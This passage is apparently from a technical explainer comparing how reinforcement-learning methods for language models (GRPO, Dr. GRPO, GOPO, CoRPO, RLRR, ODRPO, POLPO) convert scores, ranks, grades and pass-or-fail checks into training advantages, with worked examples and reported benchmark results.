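A trainer can also limit the influence of outliers without discarding the gaps. *MC-GRPO* subtracts the group's median and divides by the median distance from it. In the original example, with D at −1.0, this gives A +1.5, B +0.5 and C −0.5, so the top three stay well apart, but D gets −39.5. Capping advantages at ±2 would give +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −2, which is close to GOPO's equal steps.

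### Scores that are almost level

If D's low score is correct and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, then A, B and C often change places. C comes first in 25% of groups, second in 33% and third in 42%. Its rank-based advantage, scaled to unit variance, averages +0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.72. Its z-score averages about +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24 and is negative in only 2% of groups. The ranks add noise here because each step in the unreliable order of the top three counts as much as the step down to D, which is clearly last.

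If the errors were much smaller than the gaps of 0.1, the order of the top three would be reliable, and ranks would preserve it without weakening the signal because the gaps are small. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason for using ranks. The z-scores of A and C differ by only 0.12, so a model trained with GRPO would learn little about which of the two is better until responses like D had become rare.

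Dividing by the standard deviation creates a similar problem when all the scores in a group are close. Scores of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 become z-scores of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which are exactly the advantages that normalised ranks would give. GRPO therefore magnifies a near-tie whenever no other response in the group is much better or worse, while rank-based advantages magnify it in every group.

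*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a problem that it calls a worst case. It trains a model to recommend lists of items and rewards each item by the share of people who named it. If only one list in a group contains a rewarded item, the advantage is the same whether one of 40 people named that item or all 40 did. In one run, the divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the method also controlled list length.

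The division can also change which behaviour training favours. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model can attempt a question or decline it for a smaller but certain reward. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1.1, a failed attempt earns nothing, and declining earns 1.0. With an 80% success rate, attempting earns 0.88 on average, so declining is better. But if four of eight responses attempt the question and all four succeed, the attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, although the rewards differ by only 0.1. According to the paper, such a model should start attempting questions as soon as the reward for success is slightly higher than the reward for declining, even when attempting has the lower expected reward.

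A trainer can avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, or by dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch. With ranks, the trainer can treat scores within a chosen margin as tied. If A, B and C tie, the normalised ranks come close to the z-scores, as the win counts did when the three formed a cycle. The margin should depend on the size of the scoring errors, which the trainer first has to measure.

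### A disastrous response

A low score may also correctly indicate that a response is harmful. The table shows D's advantage as its score varies and the scores of A, B and C stay fixed.

| D's score | Rank, unit variance | z-score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.15 |
| −1.0 | −1.34 | −1.73 | −3.00 |
| −10 | −1.34 | −1.73 | −9.75 |

Rank-based advantages push D down equally hard whether it is slightly worse than C or far worse. Z-scores penalise a far worse D only slightly more, because its low score also increases the standard deviation they are divided by. A trainer who wants very low scores to count for more has to drop both the ranks and the division by the standard deviation. But then a mistaken score of −10 would have 65 times the effect of a correct score of 2.8.

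The size of a gap matters across prompts too. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no method can always find the better of two policies from rankings alone. Suppose the first policy is better by 0.1 on one prompt and the second is better by 4.0 on another. If we swap the two gaps, every ranking stays the same, but the other policy becomes the better one. A method that uses only rankings must choose the same policy both times, so it is wrong once. The z-scores have the same weakness, since any gap in a group of two becomes +1 and −1.

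### Evidence for ranks and for scores

The case for ranks is strongest when rewards come from a learned model with an unstable scale. Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended writing, using scores from two existing reward models either directly or after converting them to ranks. Ranks improved the results in most domains of WritingBench, which tests many kinds of writing. GRPO's usual normalisation puts both versions on the same scale, so this is better evidence for ranks than the GOPO experiments, although it doesn't compare the policies at equal divergence.

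Pronesti and colleagues ran a small comparison of GRPO and GOPO on mathematics, using the same rewards for both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | GRPO (%) | GOPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Right-or-wrong check | 37.4 | 36.0 |

The pattern fits the theory that ranks suit learned scores and that magnitudes are worth keeping when reliable. But each method was run only once, and which one did better varied by benchmark. With process scores, GRPO was 4 points better on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GOPO was 2.7 points better on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition.

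The right-or-wrong comparison may not test ranks. Suppose k of K answers are correct. If tied answers share their average rank, GOPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 2(K − k)/(K − 1), which is its reward minus the group mean, multiplied by 2K/(K − 1). GOPO's advantages are then Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant for a given K, and the experiment compares dividing by the standard deviation with not dividing.

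That choice affects hard prompts most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Other things being equal, a group with one correct answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as that of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as large under GOPO with shared ranks. If the program broke ties arbitrarily instead, the random order among equally good answers could also explain GOPO's lower accuracy.

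Converting scores to ranks doesn't correct scores that put responses in the wrong order. In another of Pronesti and colleagues' experiments, models answered open-ended medical questions, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers against lists of criteria. A model trained with GOPO on process scores earned 19.1% of the points, compared with 45.4% for one trained with GRPO on whether its answers were correct. The two models differed in both reward and advantage, but the large gap suggests that the choice of reward can matter far more than the choice between ranks and z-scores.

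The discount that Lee and colleagues apply to uncertain gaps is a compromise between ranks and scores. They estimate each score's error range from a small labelled data set. On reasoning benchmarks, their method had the highest average accuracy of the methods they tested that combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. It beat the next best by a relative 5.2% on tasks like those in training and 7.0% on others. In their example, the judge scores three responses at about 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, although their true values are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. The discount reduces the first response's advantage only from +0.113 to +0.082, so training still reinforces that response most, even though the second is the best.

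## Feedback that also says how good a response is

Suppose a judge ranks four answers to a mathematics problem A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. GOPO gives them advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether all four are right or all four are wrong, because it uses only the ranking. Training therefore makes A and B more likely even when all four are wrong, perhaps only because A and B are better written. It also makes C and D less likely even when all four are right.

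A right-or-wrong check has the opposite weakness. If all four answers get a reward of 1, every z-score advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which *DCPO* (2025) calls response waste. Unanimous groups become more common as the policy improves. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all the answers are right in 43% of its groups of eight, and at 95% this rises to 66%. In Niu and colleagues' runs, fewer than 40% of groups contained both right and wrong answers late in training. On problems of medium difficulty, this share started at about 60%. On hard problems the share hardly changed, because the policy began to solve some problems it had always failed while it mastered others.

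One option is to drop unanimous groups, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does. Niu and colleagues found that DAPO scored slightly lower than GRPO whether the training set was easy, medium or hard, but higher with a larger model on other data. The alternative is to give the trainer more information than a ranking or a single check.

### A minimum baseline

*CoRPO* (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) changes the baseline. The trainer chooses a threshold T, the lowest reward that an acceptable response can have, and sets

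advantage = reward − max(T, group mean).

A response below T always gets a negative advantage, however bad the rest of the group is. Once the group mean exceeds T, the baseline is the same as GRPO's.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B to check solutions, with T set to 0. The policy reads a question with one right and one wrong solution, and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 if it rates the right solution higher by 3 or 4, and 0.5 if it rates it higher by 1 or 2. The reward is −1 if the ratings are tied or the wrong solution is ahead by 1 or 2, and −2 if the wrong solution is ahead by 3 or 4.

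In one group from the paper, the mean reward was −1.125, as would happen if, for example, seven of eight responses received −1 and the last received −2. All eight are failures, but subtracting the mean gives the first seven an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO gives those seven an advantage of −1 and the last one −2. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage.

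Even with the threshold, a response that rates the right solution higher can get a negative advantage. If all eight responses rate the right solution higher, but seven earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.5, the mean reward is 0.94 and the eighth response's advantage is −0.44.

The table shows accuracy on the kind of problem used in training and on the other kind. "Any of 16" is the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

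| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO, average (%) | CoRPO, average (%) | GRPO, any of 16 (%) | CoRPO, any of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

*CoRPO* interprets this as better generalisation. The evidence is thin, because the mathematics test has only 157 problems and the 1.3-point lead in the last two columns is only two problems. GRPO leads on the problems it trained on by about as much as CoRPO leads elsewhere.

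The theoretical case is also weaker than the example with eight failures suggests. If a prompt is so hard that every group's mean is below T, CoRPO always uses T as its baseline. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so CoRPO's average update points in the same direction as GRPO's would if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's positive advantages for failures cancel out over many groups. Individual updates still differ, because CoRPO makes all the sampled failures less likely, which moves probability to responses the policy didn't sample. The average updates differ in direction only on prompts where the group mean is sometimes above T and sometimes below it.

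A threshold alone would not be enough. When Niu and colleagues replaced the group mean with a fixed threshold, accuracy dropped significantly and declined late in training. CoRPO uses the threshold less often as the policy improves. The share of responses whose baseline was the group mean rose from about 30% to 80% during training.

CoRPO also depends on choosing T well. The paper suggests a value near the nominal pass mark and near the policy's average reward on problems of medium difficulty. Finer grades did not make the choice easier. CoRPO's average accuracy on the training domain was 56% with the four-value scale but 37% with ratings from 0 to 10.

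### A rank bonus on top of correctness

Niu and colleagues keep the right-or-wrong reward and use ranks to separate answers that it leaves tied. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), has a hybrid form with the reward

correctness + τ · tanh(r_max/r − 1).

Correctness is 1 or 0, r is the response's rank, and r_max is the last rank. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the bonus never exceeds τ. With τ set to 0.1, a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one. In a group of four, the bonuses from first to last place are 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0.

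The trainer then computes z-score advantages and clips those that contradict correctness, using the earlier limits of ±0.001. The table gives the results for A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D.

| Group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B right, C and D wrong | +1.02 | +0.98 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| All right, before clipping | +1.23 | +0.63 | −0.51 | −1.35 |
| All right, after clipping | +1.23 | +0.63 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
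| All wrong, after clipping | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.51 | −1.35 |

The ranks hardly affect the update in the mixed group, but they determine all of it in a unanimous group, where the answers are all right or all wrong. Clipping then removes the half of the update that would reinforce wrong answers or discourage right ones. With groups of eight and τ at 0.1, clipping affects only unanimous groups, because every right answer in a mixed group is already above the mean.

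The ranks come from the list-reading model that Niu and colleagues trained. In its training data, right answers always rank above wrong ones. An ordinary reward model orders the right answers among themselves, and likewise the wrong ones. If it scored a wrong answer above a right one, a stronger language model supplies the order within each group instead.

In their main experiments, Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 16,000 mathematics and logic problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested them on eight mathematics and two logic benchmarks. They compared the hybrid with a pure version that uses only the evenly spaced rank rewards.

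| Model and task | GRPO (%) | Pure ranks (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 53.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| 1.5 billion, logic | 12.5 | 18.8 | 24.8 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 62.9 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| 8 billion, logic | 54.3 | 61.9 | 64.8 |

Pure ranks did worse than the hybrid in three of the four rows, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the missing correctness reward. But the pure version also uses correctness, since it ranks right answers above wrong ones and clips the advantages. It lacks a larger gap between right and wrong answers. With two right and two wrong answers, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the gap between the two right answers is as large as the gap between the lower-ranked right answer and the higher-ranked wrong one.

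On the same hardware, 100 training steps took 79 GPU-hours with the ranking model, compared with 73 with a right-or-wrong check and 86 with a reward model that scores each response separately.

### When the bonus rewards style or length

In a unanimous group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels τ, so setting τ to 0.1 does not limit rank to a tenth of the influence of correctness. The best of four right answers gets an advantage of +1.23, more than a right answer gets in the evenly mixed group. Most groups are unanimous late in training, so most updates then depend on differences between equally correct answers.

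The ranking model's order among equally correct answers can easily reflect style. It learned that order mainly from a reward model, so it can inherit the reward model's preferences for certain wording and layout. In the earlier comparison, using the ranking model instead of a random order within each class raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, which suggests that the ranking model's preferences have little to do with solving problems.

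Approximate length takes priority over the ranking model's order. The length bins are 2,048 tokens wide, so a right answer of 2,000 tokens ranks above one of 2,100 tokens, even if the longer one explains the solution much better. Niu and colleagues added this rule to counteract the tendency of reward models to prefer long answers. Without it, answers were about 5% longer and average accuracy was 55.4% instead of 55.3%. The rule saves some computation with little loss of accuracy on these benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't measure whether a reader can follow the shorter solution.

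A trainer can keep the bonus small by subtracting the group mean without dividing. In the example, the best of four right answers would then get +0.05, compared with +0.55 for a right answer in the mixed group.

### Splitting a grade into levels

Open-ended tasks have no right-or-wrong check, but a language model can grade each response from 1 to 10. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured how reliable such grades are by having Qwen3-30B grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times each. For each prompt, the paper compared the 16 resulting orders using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the orders agree and near 0 if they are unrelated. The median W was 0.61, and some responses received both very low and very high grades.

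Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), turns the grade into a series of pass-or-fail questions. At level k, a response gets 1 if its grade is at least k and 0 otherwise. The trainer computes a z-score advantage at each level and adds them up:

advantage = Σ over k of (pass at level k − share of the group that passes) / (standard deviation at level k).

A level contributes nothing if all responses pass it or all fail it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the z-score penalises a failure more than it reinforces a success when most responses succeed, and does the reverse when most fail. ODRPO applies the z-score to each level separately.

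Suppose that A, B, C and D deserve grades of 9, 8, 7 and 6, but the judge mistakenly gives D a 2.

| Advantage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score, correct grades | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| z-score, D misread | +0.93 | +0.56 | +0.19 | −1.67 |
| ODRPO, correct grades | +3.31 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −3.31 |
| ODRPO, D misread | +5.62 | +3.31 | +1.31 | −10.24 |

With z-scores, the mistake shrinks A's lead over C from 1.79 to 0.74. With ODRPO, the lead stays at 4.31, because it depends only on levels 8 and 9, which D fails with or without the mistake. But the mistake still turns C's advantage positive and triples the penalty on D. Patel and colleagues then normalise the advantages over the whole batch, which limits their overall size but spreads part of the error to other prompts.

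They also tried weighting the levels differently. Their Gini weighting multiplies level k by √k · (0.1 + 4μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of the group that passes that level. This gives more weight to high levels and to levels that split the group evenly. With D misread, level 8 gets a weight of 3.1 and level 3 a weight of 1.5. A variant also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median grade.

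Patel and colleagues trained two models for one pass over UltraFeedback, with eight responses per prompt and one grade per response. They averaged the scores on three benchmarks, which test factual grounding, chat and instruction following.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.9 | 44.2 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 47.8 | – |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | 47.5 | 44.8 |
| ODRPO, Gini weights with median | 48.1 | 44.9 |

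The gains are consistent but small. On the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, the larger model's win rate rose from 56.9% to between 57.1% and 59.3%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Equal weights scored highest there, so the weighting may not matter much. Splitting the grades adds no measurable time, whereas grading each response repeatedly multiplies the number of judge calls.

Another argument for ODRPO is that its average update is the gradient of a single objective, at least when the levels are unweighted. GRPO's average update has no such objective with three or more grades, so there is no one quantity that it steadily increases. In large groups, ODRPO's objective is the sum over levels of (2/π) · arcsin √P, where P is the policy's chance of reaching that level. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the median weighting and batch normalisation used in their experiments break this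 property.

Despite its name, ODRPO uses more than the order of the grades. It counts each of the five levels between C's 7 and D's 2 separately, as if each step were worth the same. If the judge hardly ever gives grades from 3 to 6, the drop from 7 to 2 may mean only "bad instead of good", but it still counts five times. ODRPO also doesn't set a minimum grade for an acceptable response, so if three responses get a 2 and one gets a 1, the three get positive advantages.

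### Several checks without a total score

A program may have to pass dozens of tests, and an answer may have to satisfy several instructions. If the trainer rewards only responses that pass every check, often every response gets zero. The trainer can instead reward the share of checks passed, but this counts every check equally.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses only comparisons that involve no trade-off. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Suppose program L passes tests 1 and 2, program M passes only test 3, and program N passes only test 1. L dominates N, but M can't be compared with either, because it passes test 3, which they both fail, and fails test 1, which they both pass.

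Their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all rankings that respect the known comparisons, and minimises the negative logarithm of the sum:

loss = −log Σ P(ranking), over all rankings that agree with the checks.

In the example, the rankings that place L above N are L ≻ M ≻ N, L ≻ N ≻ M and M ≻ L ≻ N. When their probabilities are added, M's implicit reward cancels, leaving exp(g(L)) / [exp(g(L)) + exp(g(N))], the same probability as in DPO on L and N alone. The table compares the first update with the advantages under two ordinary rewards.

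| Feedback | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only if all tests pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed, z-score | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| POLPO | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

Scoring by the share of tests passed penalises M as much as N, although only M passes test 3. If L passed all three tests, it would dominate both others, and the weights would be +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, as in the listwise loss on the best response alone.

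In a small experiment, the policy had to assemble a program that returns "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 was a separate test. POLPO reached a 90% chance of passing every test after about 100,000 sampled programs, in all five runs for each of three pairs of numbers. GRPO never reached that level within 512,000 programs when the reward was for passing every test. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it did so in three, three and one of the five runs for the three pairs. For the numbers 3 and 11, only the input 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After about 154,000 programs, the policy trained with the second reward passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly.

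The next table gives the share of problems on which language models passed every check. MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems, and IFM5 consists of prompts with up to five instructions that a program can check.

| Method | MBPP, 0.6 billion parameters (%) | MBPP, 4 billion (%) | APPS, 1.5 billion (%) | IFM5, 4 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
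| GRPO, complete success | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of checks | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 |
| GRPO, POLPO's initial weights as advantages | 40.5 | 66.2 | – | – |
| DPO on all dominance pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| POLPO loss, ranked by share of checks | 42.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO is ahead in every column, but the source of the gain varies. On IFM5, DPO with the same comparisons does almost as well, so the comparisons seem to matter more than the new loss. On MBPP, where each problem has only three tests, responses with conflicting results appeared in at most 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger one's. In nearly all other groups, ranking by share of tests passed gives the same comparisons as dominance. Dominance is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller model's 2.7-point lead over that ranking, especially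 as the ranking's results varied by 1.9 points between runs.

The fourth row tests whether the same comparisons would work as a fixed rank-based advantage. They did no better than ordinary rewards. But Yamashita and colleagues reused the learning rate they had chosen for GRPO with ordinary rewards, while POLPO had its own learning rate, so the result is weak evidence against this kind of advantage.

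POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. On APPS, the share of groups with a usable comparison fell from about 76% to 54% during training, while a reward based on the share of tests passed gave a signal in 69% to 79% of groups. POLPO also treats all checks as equally necessary. In one experiment, a model had to solve mathematics problems while following formatting and wording instructions, and correctness was one check among several. Without a thinking stage, the POLPO model followed all the instructions on 81% of problems, against 56% for GRPO with a reward for complete success. But it solved 27% of the problems, against GRPO's 31%, and did both on 21.4%, only slightly more than GRPO's 20.2%.

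### Matching the method to the feedback

The methods need different information and treat unanimous groups differently. In the table, "wrong" means below the pass mark or, for POLPO, failing at least one check.

| Method | What the feedback must supply | If every response is wrong | If every response is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ranks | An order | Reinforces the best | Discourages the worst |
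| CoRPO | Scores with a meaningful threshold | Discourages all | Discourages those below the mean |
| RLRR, hybrid | Right-or-wrong labels and an order | Discourages the lower ranks | Reinforces the higher ranks |
| ODRPO | Grades with equal steps | Reinforces higher grades | Discourages lower grades |
| POLPO | Separate pass-or-fail checks | Reinforces proven improvements | No update |

For mathematics problems with a known answer, the RLRR hybrid fits best if the order within each class reflects something the developer wants. If it doesn't, leaving equally correct answers tied is safer. POLPO suits programs with many tests, where partial success is often a step towards a complete solution. If only complete success counts as acceptable, CoRPO would make every program that fails a test less likely, even one that passes 59 of 60. That is reasonable when partial credit is unreliable, for example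 when a judge gives high scores to well-presented wrong answers.

Grades from a language model suit ODRPO if a step means about the same everywhere on the scale. If only the pass mark is clear, a threshold uses the reliable part of the grade. If neither the steps nor the pass mark is reliable, the order of responses within a group may still be, but a judge as inconsistent as the one Patel and colleagues tested often changes the order too.

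Human rankings usually come without any of this extra information. A developer could also ask judges whether each response would be acceptable to send to a user. The acceptable responses should come first in the ranking, so a judge only has to mark where they end. In a ranking of four, there are five possible positions for that mark.
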